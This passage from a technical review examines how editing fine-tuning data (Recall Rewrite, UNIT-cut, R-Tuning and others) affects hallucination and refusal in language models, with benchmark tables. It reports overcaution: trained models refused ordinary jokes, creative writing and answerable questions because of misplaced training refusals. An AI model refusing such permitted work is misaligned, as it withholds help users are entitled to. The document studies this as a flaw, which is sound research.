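Recall Rewrite, also by Becker and colleagues, starts from the human answer and tests each claim with recall probing. The dark-matter answer depended on eight pieces of stored knowledge. For seven of them, at least eight of Qwen's ten answers agreed, but all ten contradicted the 85% figure. GPT-5 mini was then told to change the answer as little as possible, add nothing and remove even hints of the unknown claims. It kept the first sentence word for word and deleted the second.

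Recall Rewrite avoids training Qwen to state a number that it can't recall. But the deleted claim is true, and removing it doesn't correct Qwen's mistaken figure of 27%.

### What goes wrong in rewriting

Most of GPT-5 mini's edits were small, and the median response, excluding refusals, kept 97% of its characters. Some edits did more damage. In an answer about ChatGPT, the only unknown claim was a general one about large language models, but GPT-5 mini also deleted a sentence on what ChatGPT can do. In the response to a prompt quoting the song "What Is Love", it removed the title, singer and year but left in a question about whether the user wanted to know more about "the song". In an answer about the programming language Rust, the model failed the test on one claim about `match` expressions, so GPT-5 mini rewrote the working code without them.

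The 302 responses that GPT-5 mini replaced with refusals are a bigger problem. In 114 of them, at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge were unknown, and seven had no unknown claims. One of the seven answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. Code appeared in 31% of the replaced responses but only 14% of the others. In one case, GPT-5 mini discarded a working program for Tribonacci numbers because Qwen had given inconsistent answers about whether the sequence starts at zero.

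Training on these refusals made the model refuse too often. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 57.5% after standard SFT, and the refusals account for the whole difference. A rule against refusing when no claim has been removed would be an easy first fix.

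### The main comparison

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of Open Assistant for five epochs with the same settings. They tested the models on 500 biographies and the 500 varied subjects in WildHalu. Each refusal receives a FActScore of 100% here. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| Biographies | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
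|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 76.4 |

| WildHalu | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 74.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 78.3 |
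| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.1 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest scores by far, but UNIT-cut may offer a better trade-off. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims in biographies and a quarter of those on WildHalu, and left the number of supported claims almost unchanged. This is impressive because CCP, the measure of confidence it relies on, is fairly inaccurate. Wu and colleagues meant CCP for prompts that ask for information, but Becker and colleagues describe applying UNIT-cut to every prompt. In a calculation, CCP can miss a later mistake that follows logically from an earlier one.

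Evidence Rewrite did worse than UNIT-cut on both tests, even though its Wikipedia check closely resembles the one used to score the biographies. The step that lengthens the base model's answer made a real difference. Without it, the biography score was 36.7 and the model made only 2,453 supported claims. Asking a base model for more facts presumably also produces more errors, but the check can remove many of them, and a longer draft leaves more material for the final answer.

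The editing methods reduced general ability only slightly. Standard SFT averaged 69.8 across four benchmarks for coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions, while the edited versions averaged 68.2 to 68.9.

### How much of the gain comes from refusals

Each refusal scores 100%, so the 252 refusals among the 500 responses contribute 50.4 points to Recall Rewrite's biography score of 76.4. The 248 biographies the model wrote contribute the other 26.0.

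Leaving refusals out of the averages also makes the comparison unfair, because the averages then cover different people. Recall Rewrite's model declined the obscure half of the list, while the standard SFT model attempted nearly everyone. Comparing only the 248 people both models wrote about is fairer. For these people, the standard SFT model produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 48.5% were true. Recall Rewrite's model produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, so 56.3% were true.

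That 7.8-point improvement on about half of the prompts adds roughly 4 points to the overall score, so about 38 of the 42.3 points gained come from refusing. This split is approximate because FActScore averages over biographies rather than claims.

Most of the refusals were appropriate. The standard SFT model answered 248 of the 252 biography requests that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one of the 248 biographies was mostly correct, the one about the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

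In the same figures, refusals removed about 1,400 true claims and 5,100 false ones. Shorter answers about the other people removed a further 1,100 true claims and 1,900 false ones. For each false claim avoided, refusals removed about half as many true claims as shorter answers did.

On WildHalu, the refusals were less accurate. Of the 55 subjects that Recall Rewrite's model declined, the standard model was mostly wrong about 31 and mostly right about 8. One of the 8 was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. The fact-checker supported all 21 of the standard model's claims about it.

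When Recall Rewrite's model does answer, it can still invent things. It wrongly gave the Pokémon Glaceon wings, and made 15 false claims where the standard model made 4. In other cases it recalled facts that standard SFT had failed to bring out. It correctly described Monocle3 as software for analysing gene activity in single cells, while the standard model called it a brain implant. Overall, it made fewer false claims than the standard model in 215 of the 248 shared biographies and more in 22.

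The results depend heavily on the number of refusals in the training data. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues kept only 100 refusals and left the other 3,165 responses unchanged. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its score fell from 76.4 to 49.7. Of its claims, 43.9% were supported, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1%, and it made far fewer supported claims (2,989 against 5,043). On WildHalu it remained slightly more accurate than UNIT-cut, again with fewer supported claims. Careful probing therefore seems to help with biographies mainly when the training data also contains enough refusals.

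### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods in the main comparison differ in several ways, including the source of the text and the number of refusals, so Becker and colleagues ran a test that varied mainly the share of known claims. Every training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, each set kept either only known ones, equal numbers of known and unknown ones, or only unknown ones.

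| Share known | Claims per training response | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims in biographies | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 69.9 | 86.1 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 38.7 | 80.4 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 38.4 | 79.5 |

Cleaning half of the data barely helped in biographies. Raising the share of known claims from zero to half added 0.3 points, and raising it from half to all added another 31.2. With half-cleaned data, the model made about 600 more supported claims in biographies and 1,300 more on WildHalu, but it also made more false claims.

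All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet only the one trained on fully known claims learned to refuse often. The imitation argument may explain why. If every ordinary response uses facts the model can recall, refusals appear only where it lacks something, so it can learn when to refuse. If many ordinary responses contain facts it can't recall, it is trained both to refuse and to guess in similar situations. The faulty refusals of jokes and code make it harder to learn when to refuse, but apparently not impossible.

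This is the most direct evidence that unknown claims in real instruction data cause models to make things up. Response length also varied, but that probably doesn't explain the result. The model trained only on known claims had the longest training responses, so if shorter ones make a model more cautious, the difference in length should have helped the other two models.

The test included no datasets with between 50% and 100% known claims, the range where real datasets lie. Qwen already knew roughly 79% of the relevant claims in Open Assistant, yet standard SFT on that dataset scored only 34.1 on biographies. That is lower than the 38.4 for data with no known claims, presumably because the standard data had longer responses and no added refusals. The labels behind the 100% set contain errors, so perfect cleaning clearly isn't necessary, but three points are too few to show how much error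 is tolerable, for example, whether 90% known claims would be enough.

Dang and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the share of unknown facts about invented people. Accuracy fell slowly at first, and steeply only when most of the facts were unknown. But they used short questions to measure what the model forgot, while tests that ask for biographies of obscure people mostly measure how much a model invents. A moderate number of unknown facts may stop a model from declining to answer questions, even if it forgets little.

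Stricter labels also helped when the number of training refusals stayed at 100. A lenient rule that ignored contradictions kept 85% of the claims needing stored knowledge and gave a biography score of 42.9. The normal rule kept 79% and gave 49.7. A strict rule, which required both answers to agree on at least three of the five questions, kept 54% and gave 53.2. Compared with the normal rule, the strict rule raised the number of supported claims in biographies from 2,989 to 3,198 but lowered it on WildHalu from 6,006 to 5,206.

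### Cost and dependence on other models

Rewriting adds little to the cost of recall probing. GPT-5 mini's edits cost $3.44 for the whole Open Assistant set and brought the total to $43.98. Writing the questions cost $27.64, most of the total. The total excludes the computing time for the base model's answers. The table shows what each method requires and what a developer can keep when the base model changes.

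| Method | Work for the base model | Work for other models | Reusable for a new base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA | Ten full responses per prompt | Compare meanings, rate quality | Quality ratings |
| UNIT-cut | Token probabilities for each response | Split claims, compare alternative words, rewrite | Claims |
| Evidence Rewrite | Two full responses per factual prompt | Sort prompts, check claims, write answers | Sorting of prompts |
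| Recall Rewrite | Ten short answers per claim | Write questions, judge answers, edit | Claims and questions |

NOVA depends least on a powerful outside model. The model it uses to judge meaning has only 0.3 billion parameters, and when Si and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o, the biography score fell from 50.5 to 50.0. NOVA also selects responses without changing them, so it adds no other model's writing to them.

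Editing gives the outside model, or teacher, much more influence. In Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini decides what counts as a claim, how to ask about it, whether an answer agrees with it and when to refuse. A different teacher might produce different training data from the same base model. Evidence Rewrite uses the older GPT-4o mini throughout, so some of Recall Rewrite's lead could come from a better teacher. Becker and colleagues suggest using several teachers, open-weight teachers or human checks to separate these effects.

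Their results also come from a small dataset, the Open Assistant set. Tülu 3 has about 270 times as many examples, and much of it is code or mathematics, where Recall Rewrite produced many of its mistaken refusals. A developer could probably save money and avoid errors by editing only factual prompts, as Evidence Rewrite does. But some tasks that seem non-factual also rely on stored knowledge, such as the rules of a haiku.

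Both main tests ask the model to describe a single named thing. This makes refusal look better than it would on most questions, because a model that has never learned about a minor athlete has almost nothing useful to say. Someone who asks how to treat a burn, however, may need four facts when the model knows three, and a refusal would withhold those three. The tests also can't show whether an edited answer leaves out the most important fact, because FActScore gives every claim the same weight.

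### New labels for each base model

Becker and colleagues relabelled Open Assistant for OLMo 3 7B before training the model, because labels made for one base model may not suit another. Recall Rewrite raised OLMo's biography score from 35.2 to 56.6. The researchers didn't train OLMo on the labels made for Qwen, so it is unknown how much relabelling helped.

For Recall Rewrite, relabelling requires running the base model again and paying for new judgments and edits, which cost about $14 for this dataset. That is affordable for a small dataset. For a very large one, a developer who trains several sizes of the same model could label the data once with the smallest. The larger models should recall most of the facts that the smallest recalls if they share the same pre-training data. However, the labels would also remove facts that only the larger models recall, so those models would lose some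 useful examples. Comparing this shortcut with separate labels would require only one extra training run for each larger model.

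## Teaching the model to say that it does not know

Deleting a claim leaves the model without an example of what to do when a user asks about it. A curator can provide one by keeping the prompt and changing the target response. For a model that lacks the fact, the curator could change the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" to "I don't know". The curator could also keep "Hubbard County" and add a note of doubt, which preserves the information but still trains the model to state it.

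### Matching refusals to what the model lacks

Kang and colleagues tested whether a model gives unfamiliar questions the kind of answer that came with unfamiliar questions in training. For each question in TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers from Llama 2 7B and counted the wrong ones as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then trained three copies of the model:

- The *answer-only* copy saw the correct answer to every question.
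- The *matched* copy saw "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and correct answers for the rest.
- The *random* copy saw equally many "I don't know" responses, but scattered at random.

As the test questions became less familiar, the answer-only copy gave more wrong answers, while the matched copy answered "I don't know" more often. The random copy declined about as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't. Refusals in the training data therefore help only if they are paired with questions the model can't answer.

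Another experiment suggests that the effect isn't specific to refusals. In training data from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, Kang and colleagues spread the correct answers to familiar questions evenly over A, B, C and D, but used only unfamiliar questions whose answer was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions drifted towards half B and half C. The model had learned to associate unfamiliar questions with these letters, even though the letters don't express doubt, and it can presumably learn to associate such questions with "I don't know" in the same way.

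### What relabelling gains and costs

Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on a set of half known and half unknown facts. With the true answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When they relabelled every unknown fact with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model attempted was 61.8% at both points.

Both main explanations of the harm predict this. A model trained to say "I don't know" gets no practice at guessing, and it stores no new facts that could interfere with old ones. The test therefore can't show which explanation is right.

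*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) ran a broader set of tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The base model answered each training question once. If it was wrong, one version of the method replaced the training answer with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known". This version then trained the model for one epoch.

Both groups report accuracy only on the questions that the models trained on relabelled data answered. The table converts their figures into results per 100 test questions to show refusals as well. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions.

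| Model and test | Answers to unknown training questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, early stopping | True answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2, early stopping | "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| PaLM 2, 50 epochs | True answer | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| PaLM 2, 50 epochs | "I don't know" | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, ParaRel | True answer | 63.7 | 36.3 | 0 |
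| LLaMA 7B, ParaRel | Refusal | 37.9 | 6.2 | 55.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, MMLU | True answer | 33.3 | 66.8 | 0 |
| LLaMA 7B, MMLU | Refusal | 4.4 | 5.1 | 90.4 |

Relabelling greatly reduced wrong answers in every case, but it also reduced correct ones. At early stopping, PaLM 2 avoided about five wrong answers for each correct answer it lost, while LLaMA 7B on ParaRel avoided barely more than one.

The difference may come from how the researchers decided what a model didn't know. SliCK labels a fact Unknown only after 170 failed attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues did so after one. Labeling facts after a single failure will include many that the model can sometimes recall, and training helps most with those. Before training, LLaMA 7B answered 37.8% of the ParaRel test questions correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 63.7%. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format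 and which answers are common, but a refusal label prevents the whole gain.

The refusals were well placed when judged by the base model's own answers. The base model had correctly answered 72% of the questions that the trained model later attempted, and the published figures imply that it had correctly answered only about 11% of those the trained model refused. However, the base model's first attempt was a poor guide to what it could learn to answer.

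On MMLU, where the labels were mostly noise, LLaMA 7B learned to refuse nearly every question. Before training, it got 26.8% of the test questions right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. It must have guessed the answers to many of the training questions it apparently knew, and the others, probably nearly three-quarters of the total, all carried refusals, so there was little to distinguish the two groups. The 13-billion-parameter version, which started at 41.4%, still answered 42.5% of the questions after training.

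A curator should therefore require stronger evidence that the model does not know a fact before writing a refusal than before cutting a claim. Meta's rule for Llama 3, which required consistently wrong answers, comes closer to this standard than a test based on a single attempt.

### Keeping the answer and marking the doubt

Replacing an answer also discards a correct label, so Zhang and colleagues' main method keeps the answer. After each answer, the method adds a question about whether the model is sure that it answered from its own knowledge. The response is "I am sure" if the base model got the question right and "I am unsure" otherwise. For Benedict, the model would learn to write "Hubbard County" followed by "I am unsure."

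The evaluation ranked a model's answers from most to least confident and averaged the accuracy at each cut-off, so a model scored well if its wrong answers came last. The benefit of the method depended on model size. For LLaMA 13B, the score on MMLU rose from 51.9 with ordinary training to 68.9, and the score on ParaRel subjects absent from training rose from 64.1 to 77.3. For LLaMA 7B, the MMLU score rose by less than a point, and the ParaRel score on new subjects fell from 78.1 to 74.6. The 3-billion-parameter model scored near 25 on MMLU with either kind of training.

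Zhang and colleagues also tried assigning the labels without knowing the correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most disagreement as "unsure". This usually worked as well as using the correct answers, or better. But it always marks half the questions as "unsure", however much the model knows, and it can't detect a stored error such as Qwen 3 4B's figure for dark matter.

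Long answers need uncertainty marked claim by claim. Wu and colleagues, who developed UNIT-cut, also proposed a version that leaves the target response whole and appends a "reflection" listing the claims that CCP rates as uncertain. The dark-matter answer would still give the figure of 85%, then list it as doubtful. Readers keep the detail and get a warning, but the model is still trained to state facts it does not know, so this method is less likely than UNIT-cut to reduce the number of false claims.

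The trained models could identify uncertain claims fairly well, but they identified *wrong* claims only slightly better than chance. The reason is that the training labels record CCP's opinion, not the truth. If a flag depends on whether a claim is true only through CCP's label, then

P(flag | false) − P(flag | true) = [P(flag | uncertain) − P(flag | certain)] × [P(uncertain | false) − P(uncertain | true)]

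Each difference equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. CCP's best balanced accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments was about 62%, which gives 0.24. Suppose, for illustration, that the model learns to reproduce CCP's labels with 75% balanced accuracy, which gives 0.5. The product is 0.12, so the model's flags would detect false claims with only 56% balanced accuracy. Even a model that copied CCP perfectly would reach just 62%. More reliable labels, perhaps from recall probing, would raise that limit but take much more compute.

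### UnknownBench and newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long the non-existent "Leogoteo" lives. With their main method, models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary training. The difference is large, but a model that refused every question, answerable or not, would have scored 100% on this test.

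UnknownBench, a 2024 benchmark, corrects for this by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions. Its three parts use false premises (FalseQA), invented concepts (NEC) and ordinary questions with some nouns replaced by invented ones (RefuNQ). Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions to test Qwen 3 4B, a much newer model than those in *R-Tuning*. They published precision, the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions the model refused. The figures below for answerable questions are calculated from those two measures.

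| Test | Training data | Unanswerable questions refused (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Standard SFT | 56.6 | 12 | 83.1 |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64.1 | 23 | 74.0 |
| NEC | Standard SFT | 43.9 | 12 | 79.0 |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66.3 | 27 | 71.4 |
| RefuNQ | Standard SFT | 50.7 | 24 | 67.7 |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79.1 | 47 | 62.6 |

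On RefuNQ, Recall Rewrite's model refused far more of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused nearly half of the answerable ones. The second result overstates the problem, because "answerable" means only that an answer exists. A model with 4 billion parameters won't know all of those answers, and UnknownBench counts it as an error when the model honestly refuses a question it can't answer.

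On NEC and RefuNQ, recall rose by more than the rate of refusals on answerable questions, so the model had become better at telling them from unanswerable ones. On FalseQA, it refused more questions of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. Recognizing a false premise, such as that mice catch cats, depends more on common sense than on knowing which facts one lacks, so this kind of training may help less there.

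Becker and colleagues' experiment with different shares of known claims supports Kang and colleagues' finding about placement. Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals. The model trained on ordinary responses with only known claims had the best combined precision and recall on every part of UnknownBench. When half or all of the knowledge-dependent claims in those responses were unknown, recall on NEC and RefuNQ fell to about the level of the other training methods, and precision was lower. Adding refusals to a dataset whose other responses still contain many unknown facts may therefore achieve little.

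### Refusing things the model can do

The same mechanism can teach a model to refuse requests it should answer. Recall Rewrite's training data included refusals to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a request to draw a cat in a hat using text characters. These probably explain why its model refused 30 prompts in IFEval, including one for a short joke about a man who works at the US tax office. The model trained on the original responses met the requirements of 20 of those 30 prompts. Recall Rewrite's model met the requirements of only 4, presumably ones whose format rules a bare refusal happened to satisfy.

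The score makes some of these refusals look less reasonable than they were. One refused prompt asked for a 200-word essay on the 2000 US presidential election. The standard model's essay wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent, but it passed because IFEval checks only the format. An essay with fewer facts would have been better than either that essay or the refusal.

The habit of refusing did not spread to every kind of task. Neither model refused any of 1,319 arithmetic problems. Coding scores didn't fall either (84.3 against 83.8), even though 95 of the refusals in the training data had replaced answers containing code. But a model passes a problem on the coding test if any of its ten attempts works, so the score would not reveal occasional refusals.

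*Know the Unknown* (2025) addresses this side effect by training the model in separate stages, using a method for questions that come with a passage of text. One stage teaches the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge, and the next reinforces following instructions. A version of Llama 2 7B trained this way handled questions beyond its knowledge up to 34.7% better. A simpler precaution is to avoid adding refusals to creative prompts.

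### Refusals that go stale

A refusal is correct only for models that lack the fact. If a developer reuses a dataset containing refusals to train a better-informed model, that model learns to refuse questions it could answer. Reusing a dataset with some claims cut out is less harmful, because the better-informed model only misses some useful detail.

*R-Tuning* reports that, before training, LLaMA 7B answered 26.8% of MMLU test questions correctly and LLaMA 13B answered 41.4%. A refusal written for the smaller model would therefore be wrong for the larger one on at least 14.6% of the questions. The refusals would only partly match what the larger model doesn't know, making its training data more like Kang and colleagues' random copy, so the damage could extend to questions that never appeared in the dataset.

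Even models of similar ability, such as Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, may need refusals on different prompts. A refusal can also become outdated when the base model stays the same, for instance if the developer gives the model a search tool.

Anyone who publishes a dataset with refusals should name the model they were written for and include the original responses. Another developer can then test a different model and restore the answers it knows. Statements of uncertainty also become outdated when the model changes, but they are easier to fix because the response still contains the answer.

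### When a partial answer is better

"I don't know" works well for a question with one short answer. Kang and colleagues point out that the ideal target for a long response would keep only the parts familiar to the model. In 2024 they thought such responses could be expensive to collect, but Becker and colleagues have since produced them cheaply with GPT-5 mini, at least for a small dataset.

One edit concerns how much wood a woodchuck could chuck. The human answer was based on the fact that an adult eats up to a pound of vegetation a day, but all ten of Qwen's answers contradicted this. GPT-5 mini changed the pound to "a modest amount" and revised the conclusion to match. The response still works because it doesn't depend on the exact quantity.

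For the prompt that quoted a verse from "Dear Prudence", however, GPT-5 mini was right to replace the response with a refusal. Qwen couldn't name the song, and without the title the rest of the response would not have helped the user.

Less specific answers can also be more accurate in practice. When asked about the Brandenburg Gate, Becker and colleagues' standard model made seven true claims and six false ones, including that the gate commemorates the Peace of Westphalia. The Recall Rewrite model left out those details and made eleven true claims and no false ones. Kang and colleagues found a similar effect after using reinforcement learning to discourage false claims. Their standard model named a town and characters in its description of the film *The Whales of August*, some of them wrong. The model trained with reinforcement learning described it only as a film about two elderly sisters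 living together in Maine.

When a user asks for something the model doesn't know, a partial answer should say that this information is missing. Recall Rewrite doesn't do this, because it has GPT-5 mini remove even hints of an unknown claim. If someone asks what share of matter is dark matter, a definition of dark matter without the figure is less useful than the same definition with a statement that the model doesn't know the figure.

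Even the question about Benedict may allow a better answer than a refusal. The wrong answers that Gekhman and colleagues list are all US states, which suggests the model had some idea of the country. "It's in the United States, but I don't know exactly where" would be true and more helpful than "I don't know". Before using it as a target response, a curator would have to check that the model knows the country and isn't just guessing the most common one.

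## What other training stages can do about unknown facts

SFT data may not have to solve this problem, because other stages of training could. A developer could teach the model the missing facts before SFT, or leave the SFT data alone and train the model not to guess after SFT. If either approach worked well enough, nobody would have to test what each base model knows.

### Why one statement rarely teaches a fact

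Next-token training on "Benedict is in Hubbard County" makes a model better at continuing that sentence. It helps much less with a question that names the county and asks for a community in it, because the sentence doesn't train the model to predict "Benedict" from "Hubbard County". Other wordings put the two names in a different order and context, which gives the model more ways to recall one from the other. Pre-training text may state a well-known fact in thousands of ways, while an SFT dataset may state an obscure fact only once.

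*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers continued pre-training each model on the passages for up to five epochs, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage. They compared this with retrieval, where a search system adds relevant passages to the prompt and the model needs no training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25.

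| Model | No new information | Trained on passages | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Retrieval and paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases. Training on the original passages alone slightly improved two models' accuracy but lowered Llama 2's to below chance.

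Retrieval beat paraphrase training by 19 to 31 points on a test that favored retrieval, because every question came from a passage in the searchable collection. On an existing anatomy test, Mistral's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 68.1% with retrieval and to 57.0% with training on relevant Wikipedia text. These are small models from 2023, so the gap may be different for current ones.

Teaching the missing facts wouldn't take much text. Qwen 3 4B failed the recall test on 8,199 Open Assistant claims, so ten paraphrases of each would come to about 82,000 short statements, a tiny amount by pre-training standards. But ten paraphrases still left Mistral wrong on 41% of the questions. Learning the new facts could also disrupt the model's recall of similar facts it already knew, unless the developer used a safeguard such as self-distillation.

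### Retrieval and the habit of guessing

Even with retrieval, a model may guess when the search finds nothing useful. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions for evaluating retrieval. Adding retrieved documents raised correct answers from 40.1% to 48.8%, but wrong answers barely fell, from 44.5% to 43.5%. Most of the gain came from fewer refusals, which fell from 15.4% to 7.7%.

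### Lending the model the facts during SFT

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, found a way to give a model the facts only while it needs them. Their method uses two sets of added LoRA weights, called adapters:

1. Train the first adapter on the facts that the target responses contain, with several paraphrases of each.
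2. Freeze it, and train the second adapter on the target responses while the first is in place.
3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

During step 2 the model has every fact it needs, so it can lower its loss by using stored knowledge and gains nothing from guessing. The finished model doesn't keep the facts.

The training data for long answers consisted entirely of text GPT-4 wrote about fictitious people. Liu and colleagues made several versions of the first adapter, each with different facts about these people. One version might hold only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The second adapter had to write a biography using whichever fact the first adapter held.

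The results below are for Llama 3 8B. For the short questions, the last row used a mixture of invented and real data.

| Training | Supported claims, biographies (%) | Claims per biography | Supported claims, medical topics (%) | Short questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, real data | 32.7 | 20.8 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| Ordinary SFT, invented data | 15.4 | 20.6 | 64.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts taught first | 45.3 | 16.0 | 74.4 | 47.9 |

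Multiplying the averages suggests that ordinary SFT on real data gave about 7 true and 14 false claims per biography, and that teaching the facts first cut the false claims to about 9 while keeping the true claims at about 7. Most filtering methods lose more true claims than this.

The second and third rows support the imitation argument because the biographies in the training data were the same and only the model's access to the facts differed. But the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary instruction data, because the model knew none of the facts about the invented people, while real responses mix known and unknown facts.

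Liu and colleagues also tested whether the second adapter relies on stored knowledge. They made two new fact adapters that disagreed about people absent from the training data. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. About 95% of the model's answers matched the fact adapter that was loaded. The second adapter had also learned almost none of the invented facts from its own training. Without the first adapter, the model answered 4.0% of questions about those facts correctly, compared with 58.0% after ordinary SFT on the same data.

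With this approach, the developer doesn't need to find out what the base model knows. But the experiments covered one narrow task at a time, and a general instruction dataset mixes thousands of kinds of request. The developer would still have to extract the facts from every response or create a suitable dataset for each kind of request.

### Preference training can add errors

Other methods correct the model after SFT instead of changing the SFT stage. Lin and colleagues followed both ordinary SFT and FLAME's SFT with preference training (DPO). In the standard version, the SFT model generated several responses to each prompt and scored them for how well they followed the instruction. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The factual version added pairs for prompts that call for facts, in which the preferred response had the largest share of claims supported by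 retrieved evidence.

The table shows the biography results for Llama 2 70B.

| SFT stage | Preference training | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary | Standard | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary | Standard and factual pairs | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME | None | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME | Standard | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
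| FLAME | Standard and factual pairs | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Standard preference training made biographies 22% longer and added more than twice as many false claims as correct ones. But it raised the score on Alpaca Fact, a set of varied factual prompts, from 38.6 to 41.6.

FLAME's full pipeline scored 47.9, above the standard pipeline's 42.3 but below the 49.5 of its own SFT stage. The factual pairs reduced the drop on biographies but did not prevent it.

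FLAME's SFT stage also kept most of its advantage over ordinary SFT after preference training. Its lead was 4.8 points before preference training, 4.0 after the standard version and 3.0 after the factual one. On the other two factual tests, it led by 2 to 4 points after preference training. This is the most direct evidence here that better SFT data still matters after a later stage, although the preference training was small by current standards.

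### OLMo 3 after each stage

Ai2 has published three versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, one from after SFT, one from after preference training and one from after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Becker and colleagues tested all three and compared them with their own models, which started from the same base but had only SFT on Open Assistant. The figures for unsupported claims are calculated from the percentages they reported, and FActScore scores each refusal as 100.

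| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals, of 500 biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, biographies | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 34.7 | 75.6 |
| Ai2, preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| Ai2, reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 72.4 | 78.4 |
| Open Assistant, ordinary SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 9,000 | 35.2 | 75.8 |
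| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 56.6 | 82.5 |

Much of the rise in biography scores comes from refusals. With refusals excluded, Ai2's three versions would score about 33.5, 43.8 and 49.1, and the Recall Rewrite model 42.9, though each average covers a different set of people.

Ai2's final version still does better on biographies. It made about 1,100 more true claims than the Recall Rewrite model, and fewer than 400 additional false ones. On this test alone, later training might seem to make clean SFT data unnecessary.

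On WildHalu, however, Ai2's model made about 2,000 false claims after SFT and about the same number after reinforcement learning. The Recall Rewrite model made about 1,400, but it also made 7% fewer true claims than Ai2's final version. The later stages seem to have taught OLMo to decline requests about obscure people without making it much more careful about other subjects.

The comparison isn't controlled, since Ai2's SFT dataset is far larger than Open Assistant and differs in content. But the two ordinary SFT models scored nearly the same, so the improvement didn't come from Ai2's larger dataset alone.

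Preference training made Llama 2 worse on biographies and OLMo much better, probably because of which responses were marked as preferred in the training pairs. A model learns to claim more when the preferred responses are longer and more detailed, and to decline when they admit ignorance and the rejected ones contain invented life stories. Becker and colleagues' results don't show which of Ai2's pairs had this effect.

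### When scoring rewards a guess

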